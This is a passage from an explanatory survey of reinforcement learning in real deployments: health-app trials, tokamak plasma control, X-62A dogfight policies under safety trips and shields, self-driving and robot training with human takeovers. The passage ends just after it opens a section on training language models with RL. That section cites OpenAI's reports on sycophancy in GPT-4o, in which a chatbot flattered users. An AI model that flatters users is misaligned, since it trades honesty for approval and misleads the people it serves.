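The insulin policy had finished its training before the trial. Susan Murphy's group at Harvard University and its partners instead let algorithms learn from participants during a trial. They could do this because the actions were mild. HeartSteps, for example, is a phone app that suggests a walk, and the worst likely result of a bad decision is that an annoyed participant ignores or deletes the app.

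The first HeartSteps trial sent activity suggestions at random, with fixed probabilities, to 37 healthy but inactive adults for 42 days. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) used its data for the starting estimates in a second version, described in *Personalized HeartSteps* and designed for people with mildly raised blood pressure. Their algorithm decides five times a day for 90 days whether to send a suggestion, but it cannot send one when the participant appears to be driving. The reward is the logarithm of the participant's step count over the next 30 minutes.

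That reward would favor sending too many suggestions, since each may produce a short walk while making the participant less responsive to later ones. Liao and colleagues therefore kept a running measure of recent messages, called the dosage:

X_{t+1} = 0.95X_t + 1 if the participant received a message since the last decision, and 0.95X_t if not.

They use the dosage to estimate η, the loss of future steps that one more suggestion would cause. The probability that the algorithm sends a suggestion equals the probability, given what it has learned so far, that the suggestion's immediate benefit exceeds η. This rule, called Thompson sampling, explores more when the benefit is uncertain. If the estimated benefit is 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and η is 0.05, the algorithm sends a suggestion with a probability of 69 percent. If many recent messages raise η to 0.15, the probability falls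 to 31 percent.

Finally, the algorithm keeps the probability of sending a suggestion between 10 and 80 percent. Over 450 decision times, a participant who never responds would still get 45 suggestions on average, and one who always responds would miss at least 90. Liao and colleagues accepted these drawbacks so that the algorithm would keep learning and researchers could analyze the data afterward. With these limits, the importance weight for a single decision cannot exceed 10. Unlike hospital records, the trial data also include the exact probability of every decision, and no unrecorded impression of the participant can influence the choice.

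Seven of the first eight pilot participants took more steps after the decision times than in their first week, when they wore a tracker but received no suggestions. The average gain was 125 steps per half hour. One participant did not respond to suggestions, yet the algorithm kept the probability of sending them between 20 and 40 percent. Another stopped responding well around July 10, 2019, after receiving many suggestions, but the algorithm did not begin to send fewer until around July 16. Liao and colleagues revised the algorithm because its estimate of burden had reacted too slowly.

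### Oralytics and its faults

Oralytics, a later project by the same group, encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth properly. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 79 dental patients in Los Angeles between September 2023 and July 2024. Each patient received a toothbrush with sensors and took part for 70 days. The algorithm decided twice a day whether to send a prompt, and another program chose the message at random. The reward was the quality of brushing minus a penalty for sending prompts to someone who had recently received many.

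In the Trane trials, engineers could repair the cooling system's algorithm whenever they found a problem. Researchers running a clinical trial funded by the US National Institutes of Health have to register the treatment in advance, and in this trial the algorithm was part of the treatment. Changing it during the trial would have made it unclear what the participants had received. The team therefore had to decide beforehand what the software would do when something broke.

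Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, sorted possible faults by their consequences:

- Red faults harm participants or the scientific value of the data, for example by sending far too many prompts or failing to save records. The software emails the engineers immediately.
- Yellow faults stop the algorithm from learning or personalizing. They also trigger an email but are less urgent, because a fallback takes over.
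- Green faults do no lasting damage as long as someone documents them for the later analysis.

The main fallback was a schedule. Every morning the software decided each participant's prompts for the next 70 days, not just for that day. It used the latest data for the first day, partly guessed data for the following two weeks and a probability of 50 percent after that. If the next morning's schedule never arrived, the phone followed the old one. These faults occurred during the trial:

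| Fault | Dates | Participants affected | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learning software went down | Nov. 16–17, 2023; Jan. 24–25, 2024 | 23; 24 | Followed the last schedule on the phone |
| The software could not read its own database | Oct. 30 and Nov. 17, 2023; Feb. 21, 2024 | 1; 1; 5 | Made a new schedule with a 50 percent chance of each prompt |
| Data on app use did not arrive | Nov. 25–30 and Dec. 15–16, 2023 | 1; 1 | Stored the affected data but did not learn from them |

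None of these faults came from a bad learned policy. In one case, as the number of participants grew, the software exceeded a limit on data requests per minute and received empty replies. In another, the program that delivers schedules did not wait long enough for the algorithm's answer and sent some participants a blank schedule. The automatic checks on the algorithm did not catch this because the algorithm was working. Clinic staff noticed on their dashboard that only a few participants had any prompts scheduled.

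Trella and colleagues reported that the algorithm itself had caused no red faults by spring 2024. But because of an engineering fault, the data of 7 of the 79 participants were saved incorrectly, and the team had to leave them out of its analysis. Losing data may be the most serious harm a fault can do in a mild treatment like this one, because the participants gave their time so that the study could produce a result.

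### Did the algorithm learn?

An algorithm that randomizes its decisions can, by chance, appear to have learned. Trella and colleagues tested for this by simulating the trial 500 times for each of several situations, with prompts that had no effect in that situation. They then checked whether the algorithm's estimates had moved further in the real trial than in the simulations.

The algorithm learned that an evening prompt helped when a participant had been brushing for only about 28 seconds, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It also learned that a morning prompt did not help someone who already brushed for about 100 seconds, had received more prompts and had opened the app. A morning prompt also appeared to help a poor brusher who had received more prompts and had not opened the app, but this benefit was no larger than chance would produce. Without the simulations,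 the team could have mistaken it for a real effect and built it into the next version.

### Larger trials against simple alternatives

Recent trials have tested whether learning improves health by comparing learned policies with random messages. In the StayWell trial, which *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* reported in December 2025, an algorithm chose the type and timing of text messages. Depression scores fell by an average of 25 percent, but they fell in every group, including the one whose members were only asked to report their mood. The learned policy did no better overall. It did better among participants with mild symptoms, though the researchers looked for that difference only after seeing the results. Without a control group, as in the insulin trial, researchers could have attributed the whole 25 percent to the algorithm.

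Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, ran a much larger trial with users of Fitbit activity trackers. They enrolled 13,463 people and included 7,711 in the main analysis. One group received no extra messages. The others received one a day, chosen at random, by fixed rules based on a survey, or by a learning algorithm that picked one of six themes and a morning or afternoon delivery. The table shows the learning group's advantage in daily steps:

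| Compared with | After one month | After two months |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 296 | 210 |
| Random messages | 218 | Not significant |
| Fixed rules | 238 | Not significant |

Lee and colleagues had chosen the two-month result in advance as the main test. It shows that the messages helped a little, but it does not establish that learning which message to send helped for longer than a month. The description of the algorithm does not make clear how much it used what it had learned. According to the formula, it chose 70 to 80 percent of messages at random, but a remark that lower values mean more exploration implies 20 to 30 percent. If the higher figure is right, the learning group was not very different from the random group.

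Small trials have trouble detecting such effects. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* reports a trial of messages to people with diabetes. The researchers calculated that it had enough participants to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, but adherence varied more between patients than they had expected, which made a difference of that size harder to detect.

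Step counts and brushing times are also only proxies for health. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out that improving a short-term measure may not improve long-term health, and that a missing reply can mean a participant has given up. An algorithm that treats missing replies as missing data would overlook participants giving up, which is the harm it is most likely to cause.

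### Little data from each person

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, a January 2026 survey co-written by Murphy, describes statistical problems raised by these trials. One is that an algorithm has to be useful to a person after very few decisions. Oralytics had 140 decisions per participant, while methods developed for games may use millions.

A common remedy is pooling, in which one model learns from all participants. Pooling reduces random error but pulls decisions toward what suits the average participant. The second version of HeartSteps learned separately for each person, while Oralytics pooled everyone. In simulations based on the Oralytics data, pooling raised the average brushing score only slightly, from 69.4 to 69.7 seconds, and made no clear difference to the quarter of participants who brushed worst.

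Another remedy is a causal diagram, which specifies in advance which variables can affect which others, so the algorithm has less to learn. According to the survey, no known algorithm had used one while learning in a real deployment. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) prepares for a HeartSteps trial of such an algorithm. The algorithm's starting estimates come from an earlier trial that randomized heart patients twice a day, with a 50 percent chance of receiving an activity suggestion each time. If the diagram is wrong, the algorithm may quickly learn the wrong answer.

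### Redesign between trials

HeartSteps has now had four trials, each under somewhat different conditions. The participants were inactive adults in the American Midwest in the first trial, people with raised blood pressure in the Northwest in the second and third, and people with obesity in the Southwest in the fourth. The team also removed suggestions that did not work, added sensors and changed the reward. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026) found measurable differences between the later trials in how people walked during the day.

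An algorithm cannot handle this form of non-stationarity by learning continuously, because it cannot add a sensor or identify a flaw in its own reward. People have to redesign it between trials, using data from participants who differ from those in the next trial, and they need to know exactly what the old version did. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking that the same inputs and the same saved model reproduce the same decision. When an algorithm learns from its own decisions, a small unrecorded change in the software can alter all the data that follow.

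### Valid conclusions afterward

Pooling also complicates the analysis of a finished trial. Standard statistical methods assume that participants are independent. Suppose the first few people in a trial happen to brush well after a prompt. A pooled algorithm will then send more prompts to everyone who joins later, so the later participants' treatment depends partly on chance results from the earlier ones. An analysis that treats all 72 participants as independent will usually understate the uncertainty in its results.

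The difficulty is greatest when the policy can change abruptly. If an algorithm sends a prompt whenever the estimated benefit is above zero, a change in the estimate from −0.001 to 0.001 switches everyone from no prompt to a prompt. Two runs of the same trial could then end with opposite policies. Oralytics used a smooth curve, so such a change hardly alters the probability of a prompt. According to the survey, Kelly Zhang and colleagues proved that for some pooled algorithms with smooth policies, standard estimates remain valid if the analysis allows for a larger margin of error. Nobody has yet worked out the correct margin for algorithms that balance shared and individual learning, or for many others in practical use.

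## Fusion plasma, aircraft, cars and robots, 2017 to 2026

Unlike doctors, physicists and engineers have good simulators of the things they control, such as plasmas, aircraft and robot arms. A learning algorithm can crash a simulated jet millions of times without damaging a real one, so most learned policies that have controlled these systems did their trial and error in simulation. The policy must then work on real hardware, which differs from the simulator, within limits that protect the machine if the policy is wrong. Some cars and robot arms have also learned on the hardware itself, with a person ready to take over.

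### Training a plasma controller around its limits

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds a hot plasma away from its walls with magnetic fields, and is a leading candidate for producing electricity from nuclear fusion. Separate controllers usually manage the plasma's position and shape, and engineers must redesign them for each new shape. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced these controllers with one neural network on TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. The network used about 90 magnetic and current measurements to set the voltages of 19 coils, 10,000 times a second.

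The plasma moves too fast for a human to supervise such a controller by hand. A tall, narrow plasma holds its heat better but tends to drift up or down, and in one experiment this drift grew at a rate of 1.4 kHz. If that means 1,400 per second, a small displacement grows by 15 percent between one command and the next, and fourfold within a millisecond.

The policy learned in a physics simulator, with 5,000 copies running in parallel for one to three days. The reward included the operating limits. The program turned each objective, such as the plasma current or the distance from a target shape, into a quality score between 0 and 1 and combined the scores into one number. It often used a weighted geometric mean, which favors improving the worst score. With equal weights, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have a geometric mean of 0.30. Raising the 0.1 to 0.2 increases the mean to 0.42, while raising the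 0.9 to 1.0 increases it only to 0.32.

Some limits were stricter, including the maximum coil current and a limit on the edge safety factor, a measure of how the magnetic field winds around the ring. If the simulated plasma crossed one of them, the run ended at once with a large negative reward. Because future rewards were discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, the learner had a strong reason to avoid limits it was about to reach, but little reason to avoid a situation that would break one much later. Perfect control earned 0.01 per step, or 100 per second, so even endless perfect control had a discounted value of only 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. A hypothetical penalty of 5 would count as 1.8 if it lay 10 milliseconds ahead, but only 0.03 if it lay 50 milliseconds ahead.

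Degrave and colleagues used the same two tools, rewards and early endings, to keep the policy away from conditions that the simulator represented badly, which they called learned-region avoidance. For example, TCV's power supplies can get stuck at zero output when a coil's current changes direction and the requested voltage is too low. The researchers gave lower rewards for currents near zero instead of modeling this fault. The policy learned to apply a higher voltage when reversing a current, so the current passed quickly through the range where the supplies get stuck.

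The researchers handled other uncertainties by varying the simulator. Each run began with new values for the plasma's electrical resistance, pressure and current distribution, drawn from ranges based on past experiments. The policy could not observe these values, so it had to work across the full ranges. The simulator also included measurement noise, delays and voltage errors estimated from the real machine.

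Each experiment on TCV began with a conventional controller, which formed the plasma and then handed control to the fixed policy after a preset time, 0.087 seconds in one case. In a test that covered the main stages of an experiment, the root-mean-square error was 0.62 kiloamperes for the plasma current and 0.75 centimeters for the plasma's shape. The researchers had considered errors of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimeters acceptable. Other policies produced several unusual shapes, including two separate plasmas held in the vessel at once for a fifth of a second.

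These live trials used a policy trained only in simulation, and they show that the simulator was good enough for magnetic control. They are weaker evidence about safety. Training penalized conditions associated with disruptions, which are sudden losses of the plasma that can damage a tokamak, but Degrave and colleagues say that their policies are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions. For any tokamak that cannot tolerate disruptions, they recommend adding a protection layer, such as a simpler fallback controller or an interlock that shuts the experiment down. They do not report whether TCV's own protection systems intervened, so the results do not show how the policy and such a layer work together.

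### Holding a predicted risk below a threshold

A later experiment in the United States tried to prevent tearing instabilities, one of the main causes of disruptions. Even a few disruptions could irreversibly damage ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France. In a tearing instability, magnetic field lines in the plasma break and reconnect, and heat escapes. Higher pressure produces more fusion but tends to make tearing more likely.

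Physics calculations of this instability are too slow to use during an experiment. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, instead trained a neural network on past experiments at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. From the plasma's present condition and the planned control settings, it predicted the pressure 25 milliseconds later and the likelihood of tearing, which they called tearability. This network then served as the simulator in which a second network learned to control the plasma. The reward was

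R = β_N if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise,

where β_N is the normalized plasma pressure, T is the tearability, between 0 and 1, and k is a threshold that the researchers chose. With k = 0.5, a pressure of 2.3 earns 2.3 when the tearability is 0.49 and −0.01 when it is 0.51. The controller should therefore raise the pressure until the predicted risk is just below the threshold. This is still a penalty in the reward and not a constraint, but the sudden drop leaves little to gain from crossing the line.

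The policy chose only the total power of the heating beams and the shape of the top of the plasma. DIII-D's existing control system translated these choices into commands for individual beams and coils, and held other quantities at values similar to those planned for ITER. Reducing the beam power lowers the plasma pressure, which in some conditions makes tearing more likely. A simple backup rule that cut the power whenever the risk rose could therefore increase the risk further.

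Seo and colleagues described these experiments, which physicists call discharges:

| Control | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Conventional, target pressure 1.7 | Stable |
| Conventional, target pressure 2.3 | Tearing at 2.6 seconds, disruption at 3.1 |
| Learned, threshold 0.2 | Predicted risk below 0.2 until 5 seconds, then tearing at 5.5 and a disruption |
| Learned, threshold 0.5 | Stable to the planned end |
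| Learned, threshold 0.7 | Stable to the planned end, with a predicted risk around 0.7 after 3.5 seconds |
| Learned, with additional radio-frequency heating | Plasma current control failed at 3.1 seconds for an unrelated reason; later disruption |

The most cautious controller, with a threshold of 0.2, failed because its training did not include the minimum beam power that operators had set to keep the plasma in its high-performance state. The controller kept reducing the power and often reached this minimum. When the model predicted an instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, the controller could not reduce the power further. Training with the minimum in place would have given the policy an incentive to keep the power high enough to allow further cuts, or to rely more on changing the plasma's shape.

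In the run with a threshold of 0.5, the tearability stayed just below the threshold throughout. The tearability values come from the model used to train the controller, so any error in the model affects both. A 10 percent error in the measured electron density alone changes the tearability by about 20 percent. The absence of a disruption is evidence that depends less on the model, but it comes from only a few discharges, without random assignment. Seo and colleagues described the work as a proof of concept that needs more experiments.

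### Fighter aircraft and their flight rules

In August 2020 a learned policy beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight. The contest was part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a program of DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), four organizations flew their software on a real aircraft, the X-62A, in December 2022. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force rebuilt so that its flight computers could imitate other aircraft.

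The policies had been trained with RL in simulation and rewarded for fighting well. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the early simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure, so a policy could win with a turn that would break a real jet. The teams added structural limits before the live flights.

They also turned flight rules into training requirements. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the companies, gives two of the conditions for breaking off a fight: descending below 10,000 feet or coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. The company wanted almost no violations of such rules before a policy could fly. It also required the policy to win more than 90 percent of the simulated fights it began with an advantage and lose fewer than 10 percent of those it began on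 the defensive. The policy then had to pass ground tests on real aircraft hardware.

Pilots found faults that these tests had missed. On early flights, the aircraft closed in too fast when lining up a gun shot. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance from the target, and the engineers added it to the training. Shield AI reports that later flights were more precise and safer.

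Between December 2022 and September 2023, the X-62A made 21 test flights for the program, and the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. These changes, which averaged almost 5,000 lines per flight, let the engineers correct faults at once, but they also mean that the 21 flights did not all test the same policy.

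The aircraft's run-time monitor stayed the same. The Air Current describes a system of "safety trips", dating from the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the test school's chief test pilot, called the experience disconcerting because the situation seems to keep getting worse at first. The monitor did not depend on how the learned policy worked, so the teams could replace the policy overnight without having to prove that the new one was safe by itself.

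In September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against a crewed F-16, beginning with defensive maneuvers and ending with head-on passes as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to switch the policy off during them. According to a DARPA video quoted in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, the test campaign had no violations of the training rules. The published counts cover pilot takeovers and rule violations but not how often the automatic trips disconnected a policy, which would show how close the policies came to the limits.

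Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that the officials also withheld the number of fights each side won. Colonel James Valpiani, who led the test school, said that no procedure existed for certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning. The flights were possible because a certified system and a trained pilot could always take over from the uncertified one.

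Later programs have kept this arrangement. In 2025, the Have Remy project flew at least five learned controllers on about six X-62A flights to practice evading simulated missiles. Aerospace America does not specify whether they were trained with RL. The crew took over whenever the aircraft had evaded the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety parameter. One controller turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which surprised the crew and lifted them out of their seats. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced test flights of a standard F-16 with a conversion kit that lets the pilot use a switch to change between human and AI control.

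### Removing unsafe actions

The X-62A's safety trips take control away from the policy completely, whereas a shield is a monitor that leaves the policy in charge and blocks only the actions that would break a rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed computing a shield automatically from a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Such a rule can require that an aircraft never go below a certain height, or that a valve stay open for three steps once it has opened.

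A small made-up example shows how this works. An aircraft's height h is measured in hundreds of feet above a floor it must not cross. Its vertical speed v is the change in height per step. At each step the policy can push the nose down, hold or pull up, which changes v by −1, 0 or +1, and the aircraft then moves by the new v. Suppose that h is 2 and v is −1:

| Action | New speed | New height | Can the aircraft still stay above the floor? |
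|---|---|---|---|
| Push | −2 | 0 | No: even if it pulls up next, it reaches −1 |
| Hold | −1 | 1 | Yes, by pulling up next |
| Pull | 0 | 2 | Yes |

The shield removes "push", although that action would not break the rule immediately. To find such actions in advance, a program works backward:

1. Mark every state below the floor as unsafe.
2. Mark every state in which all available actions can lead to a marked state.
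3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.
4. In each unmarked state, allow only the actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

The states marked in step 2 correspond to the supercritical states of a gas turbine.

The calculation needs a formal rule and a model of how actions affect the quantities in the rule. The model can leave out the reward and the rest of the task, but it must include the worst effects that chance events or other people could have. In the example, if a gust could take away another 100 feet at every step, holding would no longer be safe and the shield would allow only "pull". An opponent who maneuvers freely is harder to allow for than a gust, because a shield designed for the worst possible move at every step may forbid most of the maneuvers that win a dogfight. The shield also needs accurate readings of height and speed, and a starting state from which safety is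 possible.

A real jet has too many possible states to mark each one as safe or unsafe. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor called Guardrails on the X-62A. It checks the aircraft's current state by simulating a backup maneuver from it. This requires a model of the aircraft, a safety rule and a maneuver that returns the aircraft to steady flight. The safety margin is how close the simulated maneuver comes to breaking the rule. If the floor is 10,000 feet and a pull-up from 13,000 feet would bottom out at 10,600, the margin is 600 feet, not 3,000.

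Guardrails also intervenes gradually. The command it sends to the aircraft is

u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup,

where λ rises from 0 to 1 as the margin shrinks. If the pilot asks for a force of 1 g, the backup maneuver calls for 5 g and λ is 0.25, the aircraft pulls 2 g. In 14 tests over five flights, pilots deliberately tried to break limits on height, acceleration and position, and the monitor kept the aircraft within them every time. It was supervising human pilots, however. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) placed a related monitor over an RL-trained controller, but only on a simulated X-62A.

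### Learning while a monitor changes the actions

Alshiekh and colleagues described two places for a shield. It can give the learner a list of safe actions before each choice, as the legal rules did in New York's tax system. Or it can check the chosen action and correct it only if it would break a safety rule, as the safety layer for cooling plants did. Correcting actions afterward can interfere with a policy's training.

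Suppose the aircraft in the example proposes "push", the shield substitutes "pull", and the flight goes well. If the learner records the good result under "push", it will come to rate "push" as highly as "pull". This does no harm while the shield is in place, but without it the policy might dive through the floor. If the learner records the result under "pull" instead, it avoids this error but learns nothing about "push". Subtracting a small penalty for each correction would discourage the learner from proposing "push", but the designer then has to choose the size of the penalty.

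*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the problem for neural-network policies. Training improves such a policy by calculating how a slight change in its output would change the expected reward. When a monitor replaces the output with a fixed safe action, a slight change in the output has no effect, so the calculation gives no direction for improvement. The monitor therefore prevents learning in the situations where the policy made a dangerous choice.

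Their method, AutoSafe, mixes the two actions in much the same way as Guardrails:

a = (1 − λ)a_policy + λa_safe.

As long as λ is below 1, part of the policy's chosen action still reaches the machine, so the learner can measure whether it helped. The mixture also reduces exploration near danger, because it multiplies the standard deviation of the policy's random variation by 1 − λ, which halves it at λ = 0.5.

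AutoSafe's formula for λ starts from the safety margin, which must stay above zero. Let μ be the average margin under the policy's own actions, σ its standard deviation, and m the margin under the safe action. If the margin changes in a straight line between the two actions, the smallest sufficient mixture is

λ = (βσ − μ)/(m − μ + βσ),

or zero if this is negative, where β depends on the accepted risk and is about 1.64 for a 5 percent chance of an unsafe action. With μ = 1, σ = 1 and m = 3, λ is 0.64/3.64, or about 0.18. If the policy varied its actions half as much, so that σ was 0.5, λ would be zero and the policy would have full control. The formula limits a probability at each step, so it permits occasional unsafe actions, and the design keeps a hard override for that reason. Cao and colleagues tried AutoSafe in simulation and on a real cart that learned to balance a pole, a much more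 forgiving machine than an aircraft.

The failed discharge at DIII-D came from a similar mismatch. The minimum beam power changed the policy's actions as a monitor would, but training had not included that minimum. Training with the monitor in place avoids this mismatch but produces the confused learning signal described above.

### A driver's takeover as the learning signal

A human driver can both monitor a learning car and be the source of its reward. In 2018 Alex Kendall and colleagues at the British company Wayve published *Learning to Drive in a Day*, in which a real car learned to follow a lane on a 250-meter stretch of private road. A neural network used images from one camera to set the steering and speed. A safety driver sat at the wheel and took over when the car was about to leave its lane. This ended the attempt, and the driver then put the car back in position for the next one.

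The reward at each moment was the car's forward speed, so the total for an attempt was the distance it covered before the driver intervened. Nobody had to define good steering or label any images. The best version, which first compressed each image into a short list of numbers, drove the whole route after 11 attempts and about 15 minutes of driving. A version without this compression needed 35 attempts.

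This was real exploration, because the car tried steering movements whose results it could not predict. The risk was acceptable because the car drove slowly on an empty road and the driver could always react in time. The takeover is also an imprecise signal, because it does not show which of the preceding movements was wrong, and an anxious driver produces lower scores than a relaxed one for the same policy. Since the reward is speed, the policy learns to drive as fast as the driver will tolerate, so the safety limit depends on the driver's patience.

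Cars cannot learn this way in traffic, because other road users have not agreed to take part. *Imitation Is Not Enough*, published in 2022 by researchers from Google and the driverless taxi company Waymo, confines the exploration to simulation. The policy learned from more than 100,000 miles of recorded human driving, and RL added a reward for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. In the most difficult test scenarios, it failed 38 percent less often than a policy that had only imitated drivers. Human drivers rarely come close to crashing, so their records contain few examples of how to recover, just as the logs of cooling plants contain few violations. The tests were run in simulation and do not show how much RL contributes to the cars that carry passengers.

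### Human intervention in robot training

Researchers still use human takeovers when training robot arms. In a method called HIL-SERL, an operator watches a robot learn and steers it by remote control when it gets stuck or enters an unsafe state. The robot then trains on the operator's corrections as well as its own attempts. It can learn from a correction what to do next, whereas Kendall's car could learn from a takeover only that something had gone wrong.

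The operator has to stay alert throughout. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, list fatigue, uneven reaction times and labor costs as the limits of this approach. They looked at when operators stepped in and found three main situations: the robot's hand hovered around one point, it kept moving away from its target, or an obstacle was in its way. Their system, AutoSERL, handles these cases with rules based on a single demonstration of the task:

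- If the robot's hand strays more than 2 centimeters from the relevant part of the demonstrated path, the system guides it back to within half a centimeter, but only to a point that lies ahead.
- If the hand makes no progress near the object for 20 steps, the system moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.
- Once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions, the system stops intervening.

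The demonstrated path kept clear of obstacles, so staying close to it prevents most collisions without any model of the surroundings. The table compares AutoSERL with SERL, a version of the method that has no interventions but starts from 20 demonstrations. Each robot trained for the same time and then made 50 attempts without help:

| Task | Training time (minutes) | SERL successes | AutoSERL successes |
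|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB connector | 8 | 20 | 50 |
| Inserting a plug | 8 | 0 | 50 |
| Hanging up a correction tape | 25 | 6 | 50 |
| Hanging up a clothes hanger | 33 | 0 | 50 |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 | 0 | 50 |

AutoSERL also needed no more time than HIL-SERL to reach full success on five of six tasks. These are strong results for learning on real hardware, although 50 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6 percent. The objects started in the same position each time in this comparison. The success rates measure only whether the robot completed the task, so a robot that bumps into the table before inserting the plug still succeeds. A person still had to mark each attempt as a success or a failure during training, though that takes much less attention than steering a robot out of trouble.

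Human supervisors stay attentive most easily when they have to take over often. Kendall's driver had to act in almost every early attempt, and HIL-SERL's operators intervene throughout. As a policy improves, the supervisor has more reason to stop watching because there is less to do, as in the fatal Uber and Tesla crashes that Raji and Dobbe examined. The X-62A's safety pilots were professionals on short flights, and its automatic trips did not depend on their attention.

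### Keeping a robot within known constraints

Engineers usually know a robot arm's dimensions and joint limits exactly, so they can design the set of actions so that most of them are safe. ATACOM, a method developed mainly at the Technical University of Darmstadt, describes the constraints as a surface in the space of the robot's positions and lets the learner move only in directions along that surface. Even random exploration then respects the constraints. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), an article by the method's developers, compares this to moving on the surface of a sphere, where a point whose velocity is always tangent to the sphere never leaves it.

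Most limits are inequalities, which define a region and not a surface. ATACOM converts them by adding an extra variable. For example, the limit x ≤ 1 can become x + s² = 1, where s is the new variable. Moving along this surface requires the two rates of change to satisfy

dx/dt = −2s · ds/dt.

If s can change by at most 1 per second, x can change by up to 1 per second at x = 0.75, where s = 0.5, but by only 0.2 per second at x = 0.99, where s = 0.1. The robot therefore slows down as it approaches the limit, without a monitor that stops it at the last moment.

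A digital controller moves the robot in small straight steps, and a step along a tangent ends slightly off the surface. On a circle with a radius of 1 meter, a step of 10 centimeters ends about 5 millimeters outside. Two steps of 5 centimeters end about 2.5 millimeters outside, so a faster controller makes smaller errors. ATACOM also adds a correction that pulls the robot back, so violations become small but never exactly zero.

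The method needs a smooth formula for every constraint and works best when the constraints involve only things the robot controls directly, such as its own joints. The developers tested it on simulated air hockey, where an arm had to keep its mallet on the table without hitting the edges. They acknowledge that it cannot guarantee safety around anything that moves on its own. A robot may avoid every pursuer at each step and still end up surrounded. A shield's backward calculation could in principle detect such a trap, but only with a model of what the pursuers can do.

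### Errors in the simulator

Every simulator in these projects differed from the real machine in some way. DARPA's program manager reported some differences between simulation and the first X-62A flights, and Shield AI named the mismatch as one of the main lessons of live testing. Degrave and colleagues and the Have Remy team both responded by randomly varying the simulator. This works if the real machine behaves like some mixture of the variations, but it doesn't protect against an effect that none of them includes, such as TCV's stuck power supplies. Someone had to know about that problem and account for it in the reward.

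A learner can also correct its model with data from the hardware, which again raises the problem of exploring safely. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) sample several models of the machine that are consistent with the data so far, and use a policy only if it meets the safety limit in every one of them. Averaging over the models, as Bagnell and Schneider did for helicopters, can favor a controller that crashes in an unlikely model. The new method rejects such a controller as long as the sample includes that model.

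The guarantee requires enough samples for at least one to be close to the truth. If a random sample has a probability p of being close enough, the number needed to find one with 95 percent confidence is

M = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p),

which is about 300 for p = 0.01 and 3,000 for p = 0.001. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice, and they also ran the method on real robots. It needs a rough model and at least one policy known to be safe at the start, much as Lu and colleagues needed a safe fan setting for a data center. The limit it enforces is an average over possible runs, so it would suit wear on a joint better than a collision with a person.

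Machines also change after training. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that a deployed policy should keep learning whenever it still receives a reward signal. They cite the TCV controller as one that its designers froze after training. In their view, better simulators only postpone the problem, because parts wear out and new situations arise. Their example of success is Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders, which has updated itself from live results since 2021. Although a poor match delays a passenger by only a few minutes, Lyft's engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and they ran long comparisons with the old system before using the new one worldwide.

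If a fighter jet's policy changed during flight, it would no longer be the version that had passed the ground tests. The X-62A teams therefore retrained their policies between flights, sometimes within a day, and tested each new version in simulation before flying it.

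## Language models and coding assistants, 2025 to 2026

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Developers train it first on a huge body of text, then on examples of good answers, and then with RL. This last step brought RL into mass use. In April 2025, 500 million people used the chatbot ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

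In this setting, the state is the conversation so far, the action is the response, and the policy is the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. The signals include whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

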